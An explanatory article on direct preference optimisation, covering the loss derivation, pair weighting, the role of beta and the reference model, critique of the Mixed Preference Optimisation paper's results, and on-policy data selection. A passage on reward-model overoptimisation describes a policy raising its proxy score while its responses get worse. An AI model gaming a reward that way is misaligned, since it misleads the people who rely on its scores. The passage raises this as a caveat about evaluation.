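# Mixed preference optimisation: selecting data and choosing a reference model for direct preference training

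## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs and a reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, and measures each change against a reference model, a second language model whose parameters stay frozen. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented DPO as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT.

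Developers adopted DPO within half a year. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it. Several comparisons found that reinforcement learning produces slightly better results, but teams building leading models keep using DPO because it is cheap and easy to run.

Much of the research that followed proposed new loss functions, but anyone who runs DPO also has to decide which pairs to train on, which model to use as the reference and how close the trained model should stay to it. Gou and Nguyen (2024) prioritise these decisions in *Mixed Preference Optimization*. They train a model with DPO on easily distinguished pairs, then use it as the reference for reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the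 data. Judging that claim requires knowing where the data, the reference and the loss enter the calculation. In DPO, all three appear in one short formula.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Learning from such pairs takes an assumption about how preferences arise, and most work in the field borrows it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

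$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Here $z$ is the difference between the two rewards, so equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and DPO depends on this.

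This assumption is strong because giving each response one score forces all the responses to a prompt into a single ranking. No set of scores can therefore describe a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) concede in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that maximising a reward is an imperfect goal where no such ranking exists. Conventional DPO also treats all annotators as if they had the same tastes. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this can tilt the trained model towards the majority's preferences.

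Developers build a reward model by taking a language model, adding a layer that outputs a single number as the score $r(x,y)$, and training it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over the preference pairs.

In RLHF the reward model is the middle stage of three. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses, which yields the SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning). They sample pairs of responses from it, collect preferences and fit the reward model. Then they train the language model itself, now called the policy, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new responses and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective is

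$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference are identical and grows as they diverge. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. It is meant to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The constraint strength β sets how strongly divergence from the reference is penalised.

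### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from this same objective and solves it on paper. Flip the sign and divide by β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$. Apart from a normalising constant, that is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Write $Z(x)$ for the constant, the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible responses. It does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

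$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

In the formula, β controls how far a difference in reward moves the best policy's odds from the reference model's. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

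Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it sums over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference written in terms of two language models, with no reward model left in it. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

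$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. This is the reward model's loss with $\hat r$ standing where the reward stood, and $\hat r$ goes by the name of implicit reward. A response has a positive implicit reward if the policy finds it more probable than the reference does. The substitution costs no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, so long as the reference gives every response some probability, an implicit reward can express any reward function, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone and affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

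### The weight on each pair

Regrouping the four log-probabilities makes the formula easier to read. Call the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one the policy margin, $m_\theta$, under the policy, and the reference margin, $m_{\text{ref}}$, under the reference. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) writes the loss this way, and so does the code in the original paper:

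$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Its gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,w\,\nabla_\theta m_\theta,\qquad w=\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\text{ref}}-m_\theta)\big)$$

The gradient of the policy margin, $\nabla_\theta m_\theta$, gives the direction of the update, toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pair affects the update. The original paper gives the weight correctly in its main text but reverses its sign in an appendix. The weight matters in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model on forum summaries with a naive method that lacks it, the model degenerated into long strings of the word "when".

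Suppose the policy assigns a log-probability of −40 to the chosen response and −50 to the rejected one, while the reference model assigns −42 and −49. Such values are ordinary because each is a sum over all the tokens in a response. Both models assign the chosen response a higher probability, with a margin of 10 for the policy and 7 for the reference. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 for the chosen response and −0.1 for the rejected one, the loss is −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.554, and the weight is σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.426.

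If we keep the policy and the label the same but swap the reference's two numbers, the reference margin becomes −7. A pair is called pessimistic when, as here, the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability. The policy's margin is now 17 above the reference's, up from 3. The loss drops to about 0.168 and the weight to about 0.154, little more than a third of what it was, so the pair now contributes much less to training even though the policy is the same.

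The weight can therefore be lower when the policy ranks a pair wrongly than when it ranks one correctly. If the policy margin on the pessimistic pair had reached only −2, the policy would still rank the two responses wrongly, but the weight would already have fallen to 0.378. With the first reference, a policy margin of 2 would mean a correct ranking and a weight of 0.622. The original paper describes the weight as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", which is true of the implicit reward but not of the policy's own ranking. DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference in the right direction, wherever the reference started.

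In the usual set-up the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference. Each pair's policy margin then equals its reference margin, so the difference is zero and the weight is σ(0) = 0.5, whatever β is. The first update therefore treats easy, hard and mislabelled pairs alike, except for differences in the size of their gradients. The weights become unequal only as the policy changes. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) call the reference a "data weight adjuster" and regard the uniform start as a waste, citing research on other learning problems in which unequal weights helped. But unequal weights help only if they favour the right pairs, so the algebra alone can't show whether a uniform start is wasteful.

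### Where data, reference and loss enter

The data determine which pairs appear in the average and which response in each pair gets the plus sign. The reference contributes one number per pair, the offset $m_{\text{ref}}$. This offset is constant because neither the reference nor the dataset changes during training, and Lambert recommends computing the reference's log-probabilities once, before training, to save memory. Choosing between two reference models in DPO, however large or different they are, therefore means choosing between two lists of offsets. PPO differs because its reference has to score responses generated during training. SimPO, a later loss that has no reference, drops the offset.

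The loss function sets the shape of the curve that turns the distance from the reference into a weight. Tang and colleagues show that DPO and two well-known alternatives apply different convex functions to the same quantity, $u=\beta(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})$. DPO uses $\log(1+e^{-u})$. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), leaving aside an extra supervised term in its original form, uses $\max(0,1-u)$, and IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses $(u-1)^2$. The slope of each function, with its sign flipped, is the weight on the pair:

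| Case | $u$ | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, policy identical to reference | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Worked pair, reference margin 7 | 0.3 | 0.426 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Worked pair, reference margin −7 | 1.7 | 0.154 | 0 | −1.4 |

The three losses treat the pessimistic pair differently: DPO keeps pushing the margin up, but more gently, SLiC stops, and IPO pulls the margin back down. Changing the reference model moves a pair to a different point on the loss curve, and changing the loss replaces the curve itself. Each change can partly substitute for the other, so when an experiment makes both, it is hard to tell which one caused an improvement.

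### What β controls in practice

β sets how far the policy margin must rise above the reference margin before a pair's weight becomes small. Under DPO, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the margin has grown by about 2.2/β, which is 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. A large β therefore keeps the policy near the reference. It also makes the weight depend more on the reference. At β = 0.01, the worked pair's two weights would be nearly equal, at 0.493 and 0.458, while at β = 1 they would be 0.047 and practically zero.

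Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with hardly any tuning. Pan and colleagues searched from 0.005 to 1.0 on newer models with the ordinary reference model, and found that DPO did best with β between 0.005 and 0.05. The best β also differs between losses. In the summarisation experiments of Tang and colleagues, the squared loss did best with β near 1 and most of the others with β near 10, because the squared loss constrains the policy more strongly at the same β. Comparing losses at one shared β therefore partly compares how strongly they constrain the policy.

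In the exact solution from the derivation, β fixes the model's KL divergence from the reference model, and Lambert describes β in roughly those terms. Actual training departs from that solution in two ways, both of which Tang and colleagues examine, so β does not fix the KL divergence of the finished model.

DPO measures the policy's distance from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over responses that the policy generates. Tang and colleagues show that, close to the reference, the DPO loss acts like a penalty on the squared difference $(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})^2$ over the dataset's pairs, where $m$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. In their runs, this penalty and the true KL divergence rose together while the policy stayed near the reference. With a small β, the policy moved further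 away and the two were less closely related. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference on every pair in the dataset but drift on responses outside it.

The number of training steps, like β, affects how far DPO moves a model from its reference. If each pair has one fixed label, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin. Widening the margin always lowers the loss, and the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks without reaching zero. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses, a consistent ranking and a reference that gives all three equal probability. Losses shaped like DPO's keep pushing the probability of the top response towards 1 despite the penalty for leaving the reference, while the hinge and squared losses stop before that point. They add that real preferences are rarely so clean and that DPO behaves reasonably well on them. Still, with a single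 β, their models passed through a range of KL divergences from the reference during training, and judged quality first rose with the divergence and then fell.

### The original advice on the reference

The derivation assumes that the reference model generated the responses. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, one samples both responses from the reference model, has people label them, and then trains. They recognised that most users would rather download an existing dataset. For that case, they recommend using the SFT model that generated the responses as the reference, if it is available. If it isn't, they recommend fine-tuning another model on the chosen responses alone and using the result, to narrow the gap between the missing model and its substitute.

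Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in three settings, which differed in how closely the reference model matched the model that produced the data. For film reviews, they trained an SFT model, sampled four continuations from it for each of 25,000 openings, and built the pairs from those, so all the data came from the reference model. For forum summaries, they used a public SFT model as the reference, but the preferences were over samples from a different model with similar training. For dialogue, they had 170,000 conversations with responses from an unknown large model, so they made a substitute reference by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen responses. DPO did well in all three settings. But they never held the data fixed and varied the reference, so their rule for choosing a reference is supported by the argument about mismatch and not by a test. The substitute was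 also trained on the chosen responses and not the rejected ones, which should tend to make its reference margins higher than the missing model's.

### What the reported numbers measure

Studies of DPO mostly report three kinds of result. The simplest is a reward-model score, the average score a reward model gives the trained model's responses. It is quick to compute, but it reflects the reward model's errors, and it overstates the quality of a model trained on pairs that the same reward model labelled.

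AlpacaEval 2 has a model answer 805 instructions and asks GPT-4 Turbo whether it prefers each answer to one from a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate favours longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model itself scored 22.9% when asked for concise answers and 64.3% when asked for detailed ones. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% with the same prompts, and its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length alone still shifted one model's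 length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%, which is more than many of the gains reported in papers on DPO.

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 demanding prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the possible pairs with confidence, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Pan and colleagues, like many others, report Arena-Hard win rates without correcting for length.

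## The Mixed Preference Optimisation procedure and its results

Mixed Preference Optimisation (MPO) trains a model with DPO and then with PPO, in the hope that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, which resemble the policy's own less and less as training proceeds, a mismatch called distribution shift. It also treats every label as reliable, even where the two responses are about equally good. PPO avoids distribution shift because it continually samples new responses, but its KL penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Gou and Nguyen argue that this limits the search to policies near a mediocre model, so they penalise distance from the DPO model instead.

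### How the two stages work

The procedure needs an SFT model and a reward model, which Gou and Nguyen train on human preference pairs in the usual way. The later steps don't use these pairs. Instead, the SFT model generates two new responses to every prompt in the dataset, and the reward model scores both. The response with the higher score becomes the chosen response. If the gap between the scores exceeds a threshold, the pair goes into the easy set, and otherwise into the hard set.

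A pair of responses goes in the easy set if its reward gap is above the threshold, so a pair with a gap of 1.4 is easy at a threshold of 1 but not at a threshold of 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 means an 88% chance that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring response, against 73% for a gap of 1, if the reward model is well calibrated. Gou and Nguyen found that their reward model was less accurate at picking the response people had preferred when the gap was smaller. In HH-RLHF, one of their two datasets, more than half the pairs had a gap below 1.

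DPO then trains the policy on the easy pairs, with the SFT model as the reference, as Rafailov and colleagues advised. The "better reference model" in the paper's title has no part in this stage. It comes in afterwards, when PPO starts from the finished DPO model and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_h,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}}\big)$$

where $D_h$ is the set of hard prompts. Ordinary RLHF would use the SFT model in both places and draw on all the prompts. It would be easy to take the title as advice to replace the reference inside DPO, but Gou and Nguyen recommend a better reference for PPO only.

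PPO uses the hard prompts but not the hard pairs, because it generates and scores its own responses, so "hard" describes a prompt only loosely. Similar scores for two samples may mean that the SFT model answers the prompt badly, that it answers consistently well, or that the scores were close by chance. Sampling again could move the same prompt into the easy set.

Gou and Nguyen attribute the noise in the hard set to people judging responses of similar quality. But in their algorithm the reward model determines which of the new responses is labelled as chosen, so no person judged these pairs. People's mistakes can still affect the labels, but only through what the reward model learned from them.

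### Models, data and settings

All the experiments use Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and two public datasets. HH-RLHF contains dialogues with an assistant, in which people picked the more helpful or the less harmful of two responses. Its 86,311 training examples are split almost evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with summaries. It has 116,722 examples for supervised fine-tuning and another 178,944 with preferences. HH-RLHF has no separate set of example responses, so Gou and Nguyen fine-tuned on the responses people had chosen.

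The reward model agreed with the human label on 73% of held-out pairs from HH-RLHF and 78% of those from TL;DR, in line with earlier work.

DPO used a β of 0.1 on both datasets. The initial KL coefficient in PPO was 0.4 on HH-RLHF and 0.1 on TL;DR. For comparison, Gou and Nguyen trained one model with DPO alone and one with PPO alone, each on all the prompts. MPO also uses all the prompts, but each prompt appears in only one of its two stages. They report that MPO's training time falls between those of DPO and PPO. They also trained a model, DPO-base, on the datasets' original human-labelled pairs, without new samples.

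### Reward scores

The main results are average scores from the reward model on test prompts. The threshold labels in the revised paper need a correction before these scores make sense. Gou and Nguyen report that, of 80,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a threshold of 1 leaves 20,000 in the easy set and a threshold of 2 leaves 40,000. Their algorithm cannot produce this, because raising the threshold can only move pairs out of the easy set. The two labels must have changed places, so the better MPO model, with 20,000 easy and 60,000 hard prompts, belongs to threshold 2. This also fits their explanation that the better model owes its lead to cleaner data in the DPO stage. With the labels corrected, the scores are:

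| Model | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.938 | 1.108 |
| DPO-base (original pairs, human labels) | 1.499 | 2.911 |
| DPO (new pairs, reward-model labels) | 1.859 | 2.816 |
| PPO | 2.513 | 3.460 |
| MPO, threshold 1 | 2.22 | 3.569 |
| MPO, threshold 2 | 2.801 | 3.784 |

With a threshold of 2, MPO beats PPO by 0.29 on HH-RLHF and 0.32 on TL;DR. These leads are modest, since a response that scores 0.3 higher on the reward model's scale should win about 57% of comparisons. With a threshold of 1, MPO keeps a small lead on TL;DR but loses to PPO by 0.29 on HH-RLHF. Whether MPO improves on PPO can therefore depend on the threshold, and Gou and Nguyen tried two values and give no rule for choosing between them in advance. Because the threshold is in units of a particular reward model's score, a value that works with one reward model may not suit another.

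Gou and Nguyen conclude from the two DPO rows that sampling new responses from the SFT model reduces distribution shift. That fits HH-RLHF, where the new pairs raised the score by 0.36, but on TL;DR they lowered it by about 0.1, which Gou and Nguyen do not discuss. The comparison also changes both the model that generated the responses and the source of the labels. DPO-base was trained on human preferences, while DPO was trained on the preferences of the reward model later used to score it. That difference alone may explain some of the gain on HH-RLHF.

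All the results in the table share the same difficulty, because one reward model labels the pairs, divides them into easy and hard, supplies the reward for PPO and grades the result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Beyond a certain point, optimising a policy further against a proxy lowered its gold score. A policy can therefore keep scoring higher on the reward model it trains against while its responses get worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats a high reward-model score as insufficient and calls for human judgments on held-out prompts, among other checks.

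PPO and MPO directly maximise the score used for grading, while DPO is influenced by it only through the labels, so the table probably overstates how well PPO and MPO perform relative to DPO. The bias between PPO and MPO is harder to predict. Both train against the same reward model, but a method that lets the policy move further from its starting point will usually score higher on that model, whether or not the responses improve.

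### Comparisons by GPT-4 and by people

Gou and Nguyen also compared MPO and PPO without using the reward model. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to score responses from both methods out of ten, and counted how often each method scored higher. They also had three experts compare the methods on 100 prompts from HH-RLHF, without knowing which method produced each response.

| Judge and data | MPO wins | Tie | PPO wins |
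|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, HH-RLHF | 38.6% | 39.0% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, TL;DR | 64.0% | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| Experts, 50 helpfulness prompts | 62.0% | 19.3% | 18.7% |
| Experts, 50 harmlessness prompts | 16.0% | 78.0% | 6.0% |

Gou and Nguyen also label the threshold inconsistently for the GPT-4 comparison, giving it as 1 in the text and 2 in the table. They most likely mean their better model in both places.

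The sample of fifty prompts is small but large enough to support the helpfulness result. Even if the three experts' votes on a prompt count as a single observation, the margin of error on MPO's 43-point lead is only about 22 points. On harmlessness, the lead is 10 points and the margin of error is about 13, so the experts' votes don't establish which method is better. Gou and Nguyen suggest that safe responses in the dataset tend to be short refusals, which leave little room for improvement. Agreement among the experts was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.52 on harmlessness.

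Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the experts preferred MPO 39% of the time and PPO 12%. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred MPO about as often but preferred PPO more often than the experts did. The experts' preferences are good evidence that MPO's advantage over PPO on helpfulness is not just an artifact of the reward model.

I would trust the GPT-4 figures less on their own.

The scoring prompt gives one point for each of ten qualities. One is concision, but several others, such as being comprehensive, educational and specific, reward detail. Gou and Nguyen make no correction for length, and in the dialogues they print, MPO's answers are longer than PPO's. For example, the PPO model answers a question about Beethoven in 23 words and the MPO model in 43. GPT-4 also sees both responses in a fixed layout, and Gou and Nguyen mention no second run with the order swapped.

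The only evidence on what data selection, training order and the reference model each contribute to MPO is reward scores on HH-RLHF, because neither GPT-4 nor the experts compared the variants that isolate these parts.

### The effect of selecting easy pairs

DPO on the 20,000 easy pairs scored 1.907, against 1.859 for DPO on all 80,000. On the reward model's scale, this difference of 0.048 means winning about 51% of comparisons. Gou and Nguyen report one score for each setting, so it is impossible to tell whether a second run would preserve the order. Still, a quarter of the pairs was enough to match the full set in this comparison. Using only the easy pairs saves training time, but all 80,000 must still be generated and scored to find them.

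A random sample of 20,000 pairs would have been the natural control. If DPO trained on that sample also scored around 1.9, that would mean it needed fewer pairs rather than easier ones. Gou and Nguyen do report that DPO did better on easy pairs than on hard ones. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found the same pattern on a newer model, though its remedy is to use the hard pairs for supervised fine-tuning.

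PPO also learned more from the easy prompts than from the hard ones, but it differed in doing best with all 80,000. This is the main reason for giving the hard prompts to PPO instead of throwing them away.

The size of the PPO stage also complicates the comparison between thresholds. Moving from threshold 1 to threshold 2 raised MPO's score on HH-RLHF from 2.22 to 2.801, which Gou and Nguyen attribute to cleaner pairs in the DPO stage. But the change also raised the number of prompts in the PPO stage from 40,000 to 60,000, three quarters of the total. If PPO benefits from more prompts, as their results indicate, the larger PPO stage could account for much of the gain. Running PPO on the same prompts after each version of DPO would separate the two explanations.

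### The effect of the order and the reference

Gou and Nguyen tested the other parts of the method by changing the order of the stages and the reference model:

| Training on HH-RLHF | Reward score |
|---|---|
| MPO | 2.80 |
| PPO on all prompts | 2.513 |
| MPO reversed: PPO on hard prompts, then DPO on easy pairs | 2.32 |
| MPO with the SFT model as PPO's reference | 1.915 |
| MPO reversed, with the SFT model as the reference | 1.88 |

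Reversing the stages lowered the score by 0.48, to below that of plain PPO. Gou and Nguyen take this as support for curriculum learning, training on easy examples before hard ones. But the reversed version also ends with DPO instead of PPO, and only PPO maximises the score used to evaluate the models. Its DPO stage also trains on responses from the SFT model, which by then differ from what the policy would generate. A test of the curriculum itself would keep DPO first and PPO second and swap only the easy and hard sets.

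The evidence for the order of the algorithms is better. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, compares reinforcement learning from an SFT model with reinforcement learning from a DPO model, using rewards that come largely from tasks with checkable answers. Starting from the SFT model did not give better results on any evaluation. The two starting points gave equal results on some tasks that the reinforcement learning targeted directly, so the benefit of a DPO stage was not uniform.

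The choice of reference model has the largest effect in the table. The score was 2.80 with the DPO model in PPO's KL term and 1.915 with the SFT model. Both versions start PPO from the DPO model, so the starting point cannot explain the difference. The higher score does not show that the DPO model is a better guide, since changing the reference may simply have let the policy move further from the SFT model.

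The low score is strange. PPO on 60,000 further prompts added less than 0.01 to the 1.907 that DPO on the easy pairs had already reached. Yet plain PPO, with the same SFT model as its reference, raised the score from 0.938 to 2.513, so the SFT reference does not by itself rule out high scores.

The first steps of training may explain part of the result. When PPO starts from its own reference, the policy can move some way before the KL penalty becomes large. When it starts from the DPO model with the SFT model as reference, it is penalised from the outset, and some of the training may only move the policy back toward the SFT model. PPO may also have learned less from the hard prompts than from the full set. Measurements of the KL divergence during training would help to decide between these explanations, but Gou and Nguyen report only the final rewards. They also did not try PPO from the SFT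 model with the DPO model as reference, or the full two-stage procedure without the split between easy and hard prompts.

If PPO starts from a DPO model, these results favour using that model as the reference too. They are much weaker evidence for the threshold, and they don't show how much the split matters once both stages are in place.

### The InternVL method of the same name

An unrelated method shares the name and the abbreviation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained InternVL2, a family of open models that accept images as well as text, on a weighted sum of three losses: the DPO loss (weight 0.8), a loss that classifies each response separately as good or bad (0.2), and the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response (1). The method uses no reward model or PPO and does not divide pairs into easy and hard. The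 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, rose by 8.7 points to 67.0%. InternVL's documentation page, *Mixed Preference Optimization*, lists models with 1 to 78 billion parameters whose names include "MPO", which refers to this method. A third method, Mixing Preference Optimization, from Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, combines policies already trained for separate objectives.

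*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) later used the InternVL method's three-loss training as a first stage before online reinforcement learning, the same role DPO has in Gou and Nguyen's procedure. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6 on seven reasoning benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning and 56.3 after the three-loss stage. Reinforcement learning alone reached 58.2 in about 11,000 GPU hours, while the two stages together reached 60.3 in about 5,800. The reinforcement learning used no reference model, so the first stage must have helped by supplying a better starting point.

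## Choosing which model writes the responses

A person or model must write the two responses in a preference pair before anyone can label them. The cheapest option is to download an existing dataset such as UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, with responses from a pool of 17 models ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones. Developers can also have the model in training write both responses, as Gou and Nguyen did for MPO. Or they can use a stronger model, usually for the chosen responses, or combine several sources.

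Responses are on-policy if the model being trained generated them, and off-policy if they came from another source. Reinforcement learning researchers use "on-policy" more strictly, for samples from the current policy. DPO researchers often include samples from the SFT model too, although the policy starts to move away from that model as soon as training begins.

### Distribution shift

Off-policy pairs differ from the policy's own responses from the start, while on-policy pairs sampled once before training match them at first but stop matching as training changes the policy. Suppose an SFT model opens most answers with an apology, and training removes the habit. The remaining pairs still compare apologetic answers with each other, not the answers the policy now gives.

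The choice of model matters because the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the responses in the pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training step leaves a response's probability unchanged if that response cannot occur in the data. This is not strictly true of a real language model, because probabilities have to sum to one and all responses share the same parameters, so changing the probabilities of two responses generally changes others too. But the loss does not steer those other changes towards good responses.

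*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an extreme example. The reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three possible responses, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. If the policy gives these two the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$. A policy that gives the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO could not learn to give the third response, because its KL penalty is infinite for a response to which the reference assigns zero probability.

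The example shows only what the loss permits. To see what happens in training, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response that appeared in no pair from 0.11 to 0.23. A review, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), advises against DPO wherever the pairs cover the possible answers poorly. No dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the texts a language model could write, so in practice the pairs need to cover what the policy is likely to write.

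Xu and colleagues also measured the effect on a real model, Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on general instructions. They trained it with DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of other models' responses that people had compared for helpfulness and safety:

| Training | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% |
| DPO on the existing pairs | 55.4% |
| The same, after extra SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% |
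| DPO on newly sampled pairs, one round | 86.7% |
| DPO on newly sampled pairs, three rounds | 99.9% |
| PPO | 99.5% |

The extra fine-tuning narrows the gap between the model and the data by changing the model, and resampling does so by changing the data. Both helped. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also recommends the extra fine-tuning for models that accept images. However, the helpfulness score fell from −1.62 to −3.22 in the first round of resampling, while PPO's was 1.69. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses, because a reward model labelled the new pairs and the reference model changed from the second round on.

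DPO did poorly on programming problems even with resampled pairs. Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark after SFT, 34.2% after DPO on resampled pairs and 44.4% after PPO. Xu and colleagues labelled each program by running it against tests, so poor labels can't explain the drop. But when all five of the model's attempts failed, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Many pairs for hard problems therefore probably combined a chosen program by another author with a rejected one by the model, a design that did badly in later safety experiments.

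### When on-policy responses help

In the same month, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that on-policy sampling helps most when good responses are unlikely under the reference model. "Suboptimal" in the title refers to the model's own flawed responses.

Tajwar and colleagues tested this with artificial rewards for response length. In one task the shortest response was best, so the reference model rarely wrote a good one. In another, the best length was the average in the data, which the reference model already produced. On-policy DPO repeatedly sampled responses from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. It learned faster than DPO on fixed pairs in the first task and reached a better result, while in the second all the methods did about equally well.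 On-policy DPO also did better when 95% of the fixed responses were made artificially short, so that the data no longer resembled the reference model's output. The full-scale comparison of newer and older samples used other algorithms, so the evidence for on-policy sampling in DPO relies mainly on these toy tasks.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, with large enough batches, each round of on-policy DPO brings the policy closer to the target. The next batch then covers the target's responses better, which makes the next error smaller. A developer who samples only once, from the SFT model, gets only the first improvement.

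Training on responses sampled from the policy is also limited by what the model produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. If a model never solves a certain kind of problem, comparing its failed attempts won't supply a solution. Sampling from the policy can also reduce the diversity of its responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that skewing the sampling further towards responses the model already favours makes the DPO policy more concentrated, while more uniform sampling keeps it more diverse.

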